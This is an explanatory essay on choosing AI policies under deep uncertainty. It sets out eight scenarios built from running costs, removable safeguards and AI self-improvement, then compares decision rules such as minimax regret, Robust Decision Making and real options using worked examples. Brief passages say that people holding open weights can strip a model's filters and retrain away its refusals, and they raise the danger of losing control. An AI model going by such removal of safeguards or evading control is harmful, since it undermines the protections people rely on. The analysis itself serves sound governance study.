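# Choosing AI policies that hold up whatever the technical facts turn out to be

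## What has to be decided before the technical facts are known?

Governments and companies have to choose laws, company rules and international agreements for the most capable AI systems before anyone knows how those systems will develop. Researchers disagree about how much the most capable AI will cost to run, whether people who obtain a copy of a model can strip out its protections, and whether AI will sharply speed up its own development. A rule that works well under one answer to these questions can fail under another. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival country achieves more if powerful AI needs a building full of chips to run than if it runs on a laptop.

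Governments that act too early on AI may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The review includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, which considers all four plausible. In one, progress stalls; in another, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Analysts call a situation like this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible outcomes are.

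### How developers make and run a model

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and operate other software. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and each time it makes a mistake an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. Those strengths are numbers called weights, which make the finished model work. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation.

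A model's weights are data, so anyone who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model. It can also publish them, making the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Thieves might also steal weights that a developer meant to keep private.

A developer pays for training a model once, but running the trained model, which is called inference, costs money every time. This cost has become more important with "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and tend to solve harder problems when given more computation. The same model weights can therefore be worth much more to an organisation with a large computing budget than to one with a small one.

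Safeguards are measures in or around a model to stop it from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, which changes the weights. They also filter inputs and outputs and watch for suspicious accounts. A person who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters or monitoring, leaving only the trained refusals, which further training may undo.

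In AI-run research, AI systems do the work of AI researchers by writing the training code, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Developers already hand over parts of this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and asked its model Claude what to do next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

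### Three questions and eight cases

The most capable AI could turn out to be cheap or expensive to run. If it is cheap, a small company, a criminal group or even one person could afford to run it for weeks. If it is expensive, only governments and large companies could use it at scale, even if many others had a copy of the weights. Training could cost billions of dollars in either case.

Developers may or may not be able to build safeguards that last once other people have a model's weights. If they can, removing the safeguards would take a lot of work, perhaps so much that an attacker would gain little from having the weights. Otherwise, anyone with the weights could easily remove the safeguards, so publishing a model would mean publishing everything it can do, including anything harmful.

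AI self-improvement could be gradual or rapid. Better AI could do better AI research, which would produce still better AI, and progress might accelerate sharply. According to The Decoder, in the most extreme scenario Anthropic has set out, only computing power limits the pace. But large experiments take time however clever the researcher is, and chips are scarce. These bottlenecks could keep progress slow enough for legislatures, regulators and courts to follow.

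Each of these questions is a matter of degree. Running costs could settle at a level that a criminal gang can afford but a lone individual cannot, and safeguards might stop amateurs but not specialists. Reducing each question to two outcomes is a simplification that makes testing possible, because a policy can be checked against both ends of a range but not against every conceivable future. A policy that works at both ends will usually work in the middle, but not always. AI progress could, for instance, be too fast for ordinary legislation but too slow to cause the alarm that produces emergency legislation.

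Three questions with two possible answers each give eight cases. The descriptions below are reasoned judgements about what each case would mean for a government, not measurements.

| Running costs | Safeguards | Self-improvement | What a government would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Durable | Gradual | Many people use very capable AI, but its protections hold and there is time to correct mistakes. |
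| Low | Durable | Rapid | Protections hold on published models, but developers must rebuild them for each new generation at great speed. |
| Low | Removable | Gradual | Small groups can strip and run dangerous models, though society has time to build defences. |
| Low | Removable | Rapid | Dangerous abilities reach almost anyone with a copy of the weights soon after they first appear. |
| High | Durable | Gradual | A few large organisations run the most capable AI, and regulators can find them and keep up with them. |
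| High | Durable | Rapid | One or two developers may pull far ahead, so concentrated power and loss of control worry governments more than misuse by small groups. |
| High | Removable | Gradual | Rival states and large companies can exploit published or stolen models; small groups can afford only limited use. |
| High | Removable | Rapid | A rival state that steals the weights and has enough chips could take over a developer's lead in one step. |

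The three answers may well influence each other. Rapid self-improvement could lower running costs, because AI systems doing research might find cheaper ways to run models, and low running costs would let a company run more of these systems at once. Some of the eight cases are therefore probably more likely than others, but there is no agreed way to estimate by how much. One case can also turn into another, as when a model that is expensive to run becomes cheap a few years later.

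Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on American foreign policy, also plans across "eight worlds". It warns that confident policy arguments rest on hidden assumptions about how the future will unfold, and that the United States could lose its lead if it builds its strategy on a wrong one.

### The policies on offer

Proposals for governing advanced AI range from narrow technical rules to whole national strategies. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, count six archetypal strategies for the United States alone. The main candidates are these:

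- Compute thresholds apply legal duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.
- Chip export controls stop companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to certain countries.
- Security for weights means protecting the files of unreleased models against hackers, spies and dishonest employees.
- Limits on open-weight release require developers to test a model before they publish its weights, or forbid them to publish the most dangerous ones.
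- If-then commitments are promises or laws that require a set response once a stated warning sign appears.
- Racing means trying to build the most capable AI before a rival does.
- Deterrence means threatening a rival with sabotage or retaliation if it reaches for a decisive lead.
- A negotiated slowdown is an agreement between countries or companies to slow or pause development, with some way of checking that everyone complies.
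- Transparency and state expertise oblige developers to tell the government what their models can do, and give the government staff who understand the answer.
- Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm after dangerous abilities have spread, through measures such as vaccine stockpiles and offline backups.

Some proposals combine several of these or don't fit the usual labels. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to put resilience and avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course the technology takes, rather than race or restrict the pace of progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, itself a leading developer, has said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause.

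A policy's hidden assumption is often clear from the policy itself. A compute threshold, for example, assumes that the amount of computation used in training is a fair guide to a model's danger. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, doubts that a rule based on training scale alone can be complete, because developers now gain a good deal of ability after the main training run and when the model is used. Limits on open-weight release likewise matter far more if safeguards can be removed than if they are durable.

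### Why the choice cannot wait

One problem with waiting for researchers to settle the technical questions is that laws take years to have any effect, even after they pass. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as certain biometric systems, and a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. In July 2026, days before the first of these dates, the EU postponed both. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, delays of 16 and 12 months according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

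The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in the technical standards that companies needed to comply and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Even the postponement took more than eight months, from the European Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to the change taking effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Companies will first have to meet the stand-alone duties three years and four months after the Act became law. The Next Web, citing the evaluation group METR, reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months. If that pace held for those three years and four months, the length would double ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase.

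The example is limited because no surprise in the technology caused the delay, and the high-risk duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, not the most capable models as such. But it does show how long it takes to build the systems a law depends on. Legislators can move faster when a harm is specific and well understood. The same regulation banned AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and the ban passed within the same eight months.

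In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that a government needs years to recruit scarce specialists, set up secure testing and design legal powers that are both flexible and lawful. If it starts only once the risks are unmistakable, they write, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. They are just as wary of writing detailed rules too soon, and give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

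Some choices also can't be reversed. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will deter casual misusers, but a determined person can find or keep another. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later. Waiting delays benefits, however, because open-weight models let poorly funded researchers study advanced AI, let people adapt it to neglected languages, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes also tend to persist, so changing course later may be difficult and costly.

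Finally, a government that does nothing has still chosen a policy, and that policy depends on a guess about the technical facts as much as any export control or treaty does. Harvard Law School's *Radical Optionality* (2025), the announcement of a talk, sums up one common view as "we don't know enough; do nothing". Doing nothing means that existing law stays as it is and developers decide for themselves which models to publish, how well to guard their weights and when a risk is too great. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such efforts remain voluntary. This arrangement might work well enough if safeguards prove durable and progress is gradual, but it could fail badly, with little time to replace it, if safeguards can be removed and AI improves itself rapidly. Winter and Bullock observe that people who want to leave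 AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful.

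## How can a policy be judged when nobody agrees on the odds?

A government could put a probability on each guess about the technology that its possible policies rest on, then choose the policy with the best average result. Insurers can do this for house fires because they have records of many houses, but there are no such records for AI models that nobody has built yet.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of decisions like these, start from an older distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, each outcome has a known probability, as in roulette, while under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown or may even be meaningless. In the milder form of deep uncertainty, people can at least list the plausible outcomes. In the worse form, they know only that they don't know what could happen. The three questions about AI are mostly of the milder kind.

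A policy is even harder to judge when advisers disagree about the odds. If one adviser puts the chance that safeguards are removable at 10% and another at 80%, a minister can average the two and get 45%, but neither adviser believes that figure.

### Four rules for choosing

Suppose a government can give each policy a payoff for how well it would turn out in each case. In the table below, u(a, s) is the payoff of policy a in case s, p(s) is the probability of that case, best(s) is the highest payoff of any available policy in that case, and t is the lowest payoff the government would accept.

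| Rule | Choose the policy a with | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | the largest sum, over all cases, of p(s) × u(a, s) | Weight each payoff by its probability and add them up. |
| Best worst case (maximin) | the largest value of: the minimum, over all cases, of u(a, s) | Look only at the worst payoff of each policy. |
| Smallest maximum regret (minimax regret) | the smallest value of: the maximum, over all cases, of best(s) − u(a, s) | Keep the biggest missed opportunity as small as possible. |
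| Good enough in most cases (robust satisficing) | the largest share of cases in which u(a, s) ≥ t | Count the cases in which the result is acceptable. |

A policy's regret in a given case is how much worse it does than the best policy for that case. "Satisficing", a term associated with the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Only the expected-value rule explicitly requires probabilities.

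### A worked example: whether to allow open release

For example, a government might have to decide what developers may do with the weights of a very capable model. It can allow unrestricted open release, ban open release, or require staged release with defences, in which developers first give access to vetted users and publish the weights only after others have had time to prepare. The payoffs in this example are invented, and zero means no change from today.

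| Policy | Payoff if safeguards are durable | Payoff if safeguards are removable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free open release | 10 | −20 | 20 |
| Ban on open release | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Staged release with defences | 7 | −4 | 4 |

A government using maximin would choose the ban, because its worst result is 0, compared with −4 for staged release and −20 for free release. This rule is weak because it ignores everything except each policy's worst result. If free release scored 1,000 in the good case and −1 in the bad one, the government would still choose the ban.

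A government using minimax regret would choose staged release. If safeguards prove durable, staged release scores 7 when free release would have scored 10, a regret of 3. If safeguards prove removable, staged release scores −4 when the ban would have scored 0, a regret of 4. The ban has a regret of 8 in the durable case, because the country needlessly gives up most of the benefits of open models.

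If p is the chance that safeguards can be removed, the expected value is 10 − 30p for free release, 7 − 11p for staged release, and 2 − 2p for the ban. Free release is best when p is below 3/19 (about 16%), staged release is best from there up to 5/9 (about 56%), and the ban is best above that. Officials only need to agree on which of these ranges p falls in, so one who puts it at 20% and another who puts it at 50% should both choose staged release, even though they disagree a good deal about the technology.

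The result of robust satisficing depends on the government's threshold. If it accepts outcomes as low as −5, both the ban and staged release pass in both cases, and it has to choose between them on other grounds. If it accepts nothing below 0, only the ban passes in both. With a threshold of 5, the ban fails in both cases, while free release and staged release each pass in one. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which cannot be calculated. None of the four formulas, as used here, includes option value, the worth of being able to decide later with better information.

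### How an option nobody chooses can change the choice

Suppose an adviser proposes a fourth policy, an enormous emergency programme built on the assumption that safeguards will fail. It scores −10 if the safeguards are durable, because the country has wasted the money, and 12 if they are removable.

Adding the emergency programme raises the best available payoff in the removable case from 0 to 12, so every older policy has more regret in that case. The largest regret rises from 4 to 16 for staged release, from 20 to 32 for free release, and from 8 to 12 for the ban. The emergency programme's largest regret is 20, in the durable case. The ban now has the lowest figure, so a government using minimax regret would switch from staged release to the ban because the programme was added, even though it would not choose the programme.

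Critics object that the payoffs of staged release and the ban are the same as before, and so is the evidence about safeguards. A lobbyist who wanted a ban could get one by proposing an extreme policy that they didn't intend anyone to adopt. Expected value doesn't have this problem. An official who thinks safeguards are more than about 52% likely to be removable would choose the emergency programme itself, but adding the programme wouldn't make any official switch from one of the old policies to another.

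Defenders of regret can answer that the new proposal is informative because it shows how much better the country could do if safeguards fail. The developers of Robust Decision Making, the method described below, also argued for using regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight next to the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think this practical reason matters much less than keeping irrelevant options from changing the result.

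### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Real policy problems have dozens of uncertain factors, which produce too many combinations to fit in a small table. RAND developed Robust Decision Making around 2000 to analyze such problems by computer. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

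Conventional analysis asks the parties to agree on assumptions first and then ranks the policies. Robust Decision Making reverses the order. Analysts start with the policies and look for the assumptions under which each one would fail, so people who disagree about the future can still work on the same plan. The process has five steps:

1. The parties list their goals, the candidate policies and the factors they are uncertain about. Analysts build a computer model that connects them.
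2. The computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. Statistical programs help them find short descriptions, such as "this plan fails when demand grows quickly and the new technology stays expensive".
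4. The parties compare what they would gain and lose by choosing one policy over another, and how likely the bad conditions would have to be before they changed their minds.
5. Analysts revise the policies to deal with the failures they have found, look for new futures that break the revised versions, and run the test again.

In an early study that Mogensen and Thorstad use as their main illustration, Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should add subsidies for cleaner energy technology to a carbon tax. Their model simulated a varied population making decisions about energy. They used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a far larger set, then concentrated on the five factors that mattered most to the decision. They compared the policies by regret.

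The combination of tax and subsidy could work better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology got cheaper with wider use or people learned about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how the answer changed with the odds, and found the combination preferable when serious climate damage and these departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. A politician can use this result, like the 16% and 56% in the release example, without having an exact probability in mind.

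### The Colorado River study

One of the most extensive uses of the method concerns the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement allots 7.5 million acre-feet of its water a year to each of two groups of states, an upper and a lower. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Demand has been rising, and climate research suggests that the river may carry much less water than it did in 1922.

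In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation began a study of the Colorado River with the seven states that help manage it. Planners took possible river flows from historical records, evidence of the ancient climate and climate models. They combined these flows with six scenarios for water demand and two for reservoir operation, which produced 23,508 futures. The Bureau's planning model then simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060.

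The analysis concentrated on two goals. The upper states had to let an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream, measured over ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet. Existing management missed both goals in many futures. Planners looked for the causes and were able to describe the danger to the lower states fairly precisely, as a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year together with an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions.

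The planners then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. The third contained every measure from both, and the fourth only those they shared. In each simulation, a package's measures came into use one at a time as reservoir levels or recent river flows fell below set thresholds.

In futures with declining water supply, the reliability package and the all-inclusive package left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. The all-inclusive package contained measures that some parties might never accept.

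Later work on the same river compared plans that adjust in this way with two fixed plans, and measured regret as the extra water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. No plan was best in every future. Continuing with current management did worst in dry futures, and carrying out every measure regardless did worst in wet ones. The adjusting plans had more even results but still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. If the planners thought a severe decline in supply was about 30% likely, the measures they had studied would probably be insufficient, and they would need to consider bigger changes such as water markets. Meanwhile, the states went ahead with the measures that carried the least regret.

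The method helped the states find where their plans would fail and act on the measures they could agree on. But they had a big advantage over anyone making AI policy, because the Bureau already had a working model of the river and most of the uncertainty was about its inputs. Researchers have no agreed model that links, say, the publication of an AI model's weights to the number of successful attacks a year later.

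### Is "good enough in most cases" a sound rule?

Practitioners of Robust Decision Making generally favour policies that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is a good rule. They do not think its track record can settle this, because the tools are new and the decisions take decades to play out. There is evidence that traditional forecasting methods fail under deep uncertainty, but that doesn't show that this alternative is better than any other.

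The main rival view is that people should make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy. But the policy that is best on that guess may be terrible on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. In the release example, an official whose best guess is a 15% chance of removable safeguards should, on this view, choose free release, which is worth 5.5 on average against 5.35 for staged release. If 40% would have been the better estimate, free release is worth −2 and staged release 2.6, so the official has risked doing 4.6 worse on average for an expected gain of 0.15.

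A more serious objection is that the rule may depend on probabilities after all. Analysts have to count futures to say that a policy succeeds in "most" of them, and counting them equally looks a lot like calling them equally likely. It doesn't obviously help to consider a range of probability estimates instead and ask how many of them favour a policy. If analysts then say how likely each estimate is to be correct, they can average the estimates into the single probability they said they didn't have.

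Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. On one view in philosophy, the right response to thin evidence is an imprecise opinion, such as "somewhere between 10% and 60%". Counting the figures in that range that favor a policy then measures how widely the policy is supported. On this view the count isn't a probability, because no single figure in the range is the correct one.

The paper leaves open how many people this argument will persuade. It also notes that the argument doesn't work when analysts count futures, which is the more common practice, because only one future will happen. So a policy that does acceptably well in six of the eight cases formed by the three questions about AI may still be a bad choice if the other two are the likely ones. A policy that does acceptably well in all eight avoids this problem because the cases don't need to be weighted, although the result still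 depends on the list of cases being a good one.

Another objection is that a government seeking a robust policy need not settle for one that is "good enough". It could instead choose the policy that is best over the widest range of probabilities, a rule known as the domain criterion. In the release example, with p running from 0 to 100%, free release is best over 16% of the range, staged release over 40% and the ban over 44%, so the government would choose the ban.

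Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each probability estimate is a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter names one favourite, as in most national elections, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the subsidy and the 60% divide equally between them, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version.

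The release example has the same weakness. Suppose the options also include a slightly looser ban, which scores 3 if safeguards are durable and −0.5 if they are removable. The looser ban is best over 13% of the range and reduces the original ban's share to 33%. Staged release now ranks first with 37.5%, although the only change was adding a second version of the ban. This is a serious fault because officials can always divide a policy into more versions.

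Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which voters back every candidate they find acceptable. Someone who accepts the ban can accept the looser ban too, so the two do not take votes from each other. But this only holds if the standard for "acceptable" stays fixed when new options appear. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject low regret, the usual definition of "good enough" in Robust Decision Making, and recommend an absolute threshold.

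The risk of a global catastrophe is a further reason to judge policies by an absolute threshold rather than by regret. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could stop it, every policy would have zero regret, because no alternative would do better. An absolute threshold would still count the outcome as a catastrophe. This seems right for AI policy, because a government that fears mass casualties cares more about how many people die than about how its choice compares with the alternatives.

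One limit of their defence is that a threshold alone could permit a policy that is worse than another in every respect, as long as both pass. They suggest treating the threshold as a minimum requirement and using other criteria to choose among the policies that pass. They also concede that approval voting may not be the best voting method, and that a better one might not use a threshold.

### Has anyone done this for AI policy?

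Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, brings Robust Decision Making into the debate about AI as a way of thinking rather than a calculation. The paper examines the documents in which leading AI companies say how they will test their most capable models and when they will hold one back. Mengesha argues that these documents concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies, governments and others would do together if prevention failed. Each company pays for its own preparations while everyone shares the benefits, so they all prepare too little.

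Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger occurred could lose a bond.

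The case for the registry rests partly on experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger point was, even though they understood the stakes. Mengesha thinks that seeing each other's plans would make companies and governments more willing to act. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from climate games, and nobody has tested the registry itself. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they can't carry out, the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, and filing a plan might give false confidence.

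Nobody appears to have published a full quantitative analysis that tests competing AI policies in thousands of simulated futures and searches for the conditions under which each policy fails. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an online research proposal, outlines an analysis that would simulate governments, companies and citizens as separate actors and test policies in tens of thousands of scenarios, but it contains no results. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance.

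The nearest published work is probably *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), which studied three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A program repeatedly recombined the most promising sets. It scored each set on its cost, its popularity with the public, and how far a language model's rating of the harm in a short story about the future fell once the measures were in force.

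The best set depended heavily on the weight given to each score. With equal weights, it contained only a few cheap and popular measures, while an emphasis on reducing harm produced a long and varied list. But Barnett and colleagues used only three stories for each harm, so they evaluated a huge number of policies against very few futures. They also acknowledge that their scores measure how harmful a situation seems to people, not how much harm a policy would prevent.

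Other RAND papers address parts of this problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to work out how rivals might behave in a race to build human-level AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, 2026) runs an economic model many times with varying inputs to see when an early lead becomes permanent. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), a third paper assesses seven national strategies against five uncertainties, but its analysis is qualitative.

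In the meantime, analysts can carry out the steps of Robust Decision Making by hand, testing a policy in each of the eight cases, finding the one where it does worst, and changing the policy to deal with that case. The results are reasoned judgements and depend on what the analysts think to check. They are unlikely to find a dangerous combination that nobody had suspected, which a computer searching 23,508 futures might find.

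## When does waiting for more evidence pay?

The decision rules compared so far treat a policy as a single, permanent choice. In practice, a government can often delay a decision while it learns more. Real options analysis is a method for valuing the ability to wait. In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at an agreed price. A real option is a similar right over a practical decision, such as whether to build a factory or pass a law.

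### What an irreversible step gives up

Economists first worked out the idea for decisions about nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone might develop. The development can't be undone, and nobody knows how much people will later value the land in its natural state. An owner who waits can still build next year, with better information, but building now removes that choice. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing the choice counts against building now, even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

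Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a planned ring road through public forests near Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a road is worth 60 and the forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. A planner who works with averages values the forest at 50 and builds the road. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value keeps it half the time, gaining 100, and builds the road the other half, gaining 60, for an average of 80. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces that average by more than 20.

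The OECD calls this gain "quasi-option value". It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and waiting gives the planner a chance to learn more.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997) compares the book with the earlier work on nature in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Pindyck's 1990 working paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, which preceded the book, points out that most companies can't recover the money they invest but can usually postpone investing it. Such a company should build a factory only if the expected income exceeds the cost by enough to make up for losing the option to wait.

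According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it can fail when people care a great deal about keeping their consumption steady over time. A more important exception for AI depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the opposite case, in which regulators learn about AI's harms only by watching people use it. Regulators then learn very little by waiting, and Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption.

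Both assumptions are partly true of AI. Governments will learn what it costs to run a model whether or not they pass a law, but they may not learn how fraudsters use it until fraudsters have it. Learning from use also works much better if a government can stop the use when the results are bad.

### Irreversible laws and irreversible releases

"Waiting" can have opposite effects in AI policy. A government that waits to regulate lets developers go ahead, while a developer that waits to release a model holds the technology back. People who use real options reasoning have to decide whether regulating or releasing is the irreversible step, and there is a good case for either.

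A law can be very hard to repeal. An article in the National Law Review blames interest groups that defend the status quo and legislators who defend their reputations. Some of the harm a law does is also permanent. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian research organisation, argues that the long-run harm of AI regulation is the products and innovations it prevents. Nobody can measure this loss directly, and repealing the law ten years later won't recover what was lost in the meantime.

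Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and no later law can undo a disaster. The OECD makes the general point that lost benefits and the costs of a policy can both be irreversible. If a government closes a fishery, for example, the fishing fleet has little other use.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which argues for limiting state AI laws, observes that AI has so many uses that either too much or too little regulation could do damage across the economy. It concludes that the best response is often to wait for more information. But since either mistake could do widespread damage, the breadth of AI's uses is not by itself a reason to wait or to regulate now. Whether waiting is better depends on how much harm a government could still prevent if it acted late.

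### A worked example

Suppose an AI risk is real with probability p. If it is real and the government does nothing, the country will lose 40. A rule adopted now would cost 10 and prevent the whole loss. If the government instead waits until it knows whether the risk is real, a rule would still cost 10 but would prevent only a share k of the loss. These numbers are invented.

Acting now costs 10 whether or not the risk is real. Waiting costs nothing if the risk isn't real. If it is, the government pays 10 for the late rule and suffers the part of the loss that the rule comes too late to prevent, which is 40 × (1 − k), for a total of 50 − 40k. The average cost of waiting is therefore p × (50 − 40k), and acting now is better when p is greater than 10/(50 − 40k).

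| Share of the loss a late rule prevents (k) | Average cost of waiting | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10p | never |
| 0.9 | 14p | 71% |
| 0.5 | 30p | 33% |
| 0.25 | 40p | 25% |

The formula applies when k is at least 0.25. Below that, a late rule would cost more than it saved, so the government wouldn't adopt it, and the threshold stays at 25%. A government that must choose now or never has the same threshold, because 25% of 40 equals the cost of the rule. The chance to wait therefore raises the threshold for acting now from 25% to 33% if a late rule prevents half the loss, and removes the case for acting now if delay does no harm.

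When the possible loss is larger, acting now is justified at a much lower probability. If the loss were 400 instead of 40, and a late rule still prevented half of it, acting now would be better whenever p was above about 5%.

The example also assumes that the government can't get any of the 10 back. Suppose it could recover half by repealing the rule once it learned that the risk wasn't real. Acting now would then cost 10 if the risk was real and 5 if it wasn't. With k at 0.5, the threshold would fall from 33% to 20%. An expiry date or a scheduled review can therefore make early regulation more attractive, if the legislature actually lets the rule lapse.

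A government can also prepare by spending 1 unit now to make a late rule more effective. It might recruit technical staff or draft legal powers in advance, much as Winter and Bullock recommend. If preparation raises k from 0.25 to 0.9, preparing and then waiting costs 1 + 14p on average. That is less than the cost of doing nothing, 40p, when p is above about 4%, and less than the cost of acting now, 10, when p is below about 64%. Two officials who put the risk at 10% and 60% would disagree about whether to regulate today, but both should want to prepare.

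This result depends on preparation working. If events move too fast for the government to use what it has prepared, k stays at 0.25 and the unit is wasted. An official who thinks the risk is 25% likely to be real should still prepare if there is at least a 15% chance that preparation will raise k as planned. If the official thinks the risk is 50% likely to be real, that chance must be at least 85%, because acting now would certainly prevent the loss. Preparation is therefore worth trying when the risk is fairly unlikely, but a poor substitute for early action against a likely risk that might arrive suddenly.

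### The case for holding back

In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market research organisation, Rinehart (2025) applies real options to AI bills. Rinehart argues that when technology moves faster than the law, the widening gap is often a reason to wait, because regulators who rush to close it may get the rules wrong. They have a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A full assessment of a new rule should therefore count the flexibility lost by adopting it, as well as its immediate costs and benefits.

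Rinehart also argues that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated. The US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection law and the power to recall products. Rinehart concedes that waiting has a downside for companies, which often want clear rules to reduce their legal risk, but thinks that badly drafted state laws could leave everyone worse off. Some critics say the dangers are too great to wait. Rinehart answers that speculative risks are a matter for the federal government, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

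In the worked example, this is a bet that k is high, which is reasonable for many harms. If a company's hiring software discriminates against some applicants, a court can order compensation and the company can change the software. Existing law is much less useful against a harm that spreads before a court can hear the case, and a power to recall products doesn't help once thousands of people have copied a model's weights. Early detection is valuable only if somebody can act in time, and the European Union needed eight months just to postpone rules it had already passed.

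Gibson and Tang, in a 2025 paper from Harvard Kennedy School, use the same theory but lean toward the opposite conclusion. They treat regulation as an investment that contains options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be near-existential, they don't think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. They suggest supplementing it with methods such as breakeven analysis, which calculates how likely or how large a harm would have to be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs. The 33% and 25% in the worked example are breakeven figures.

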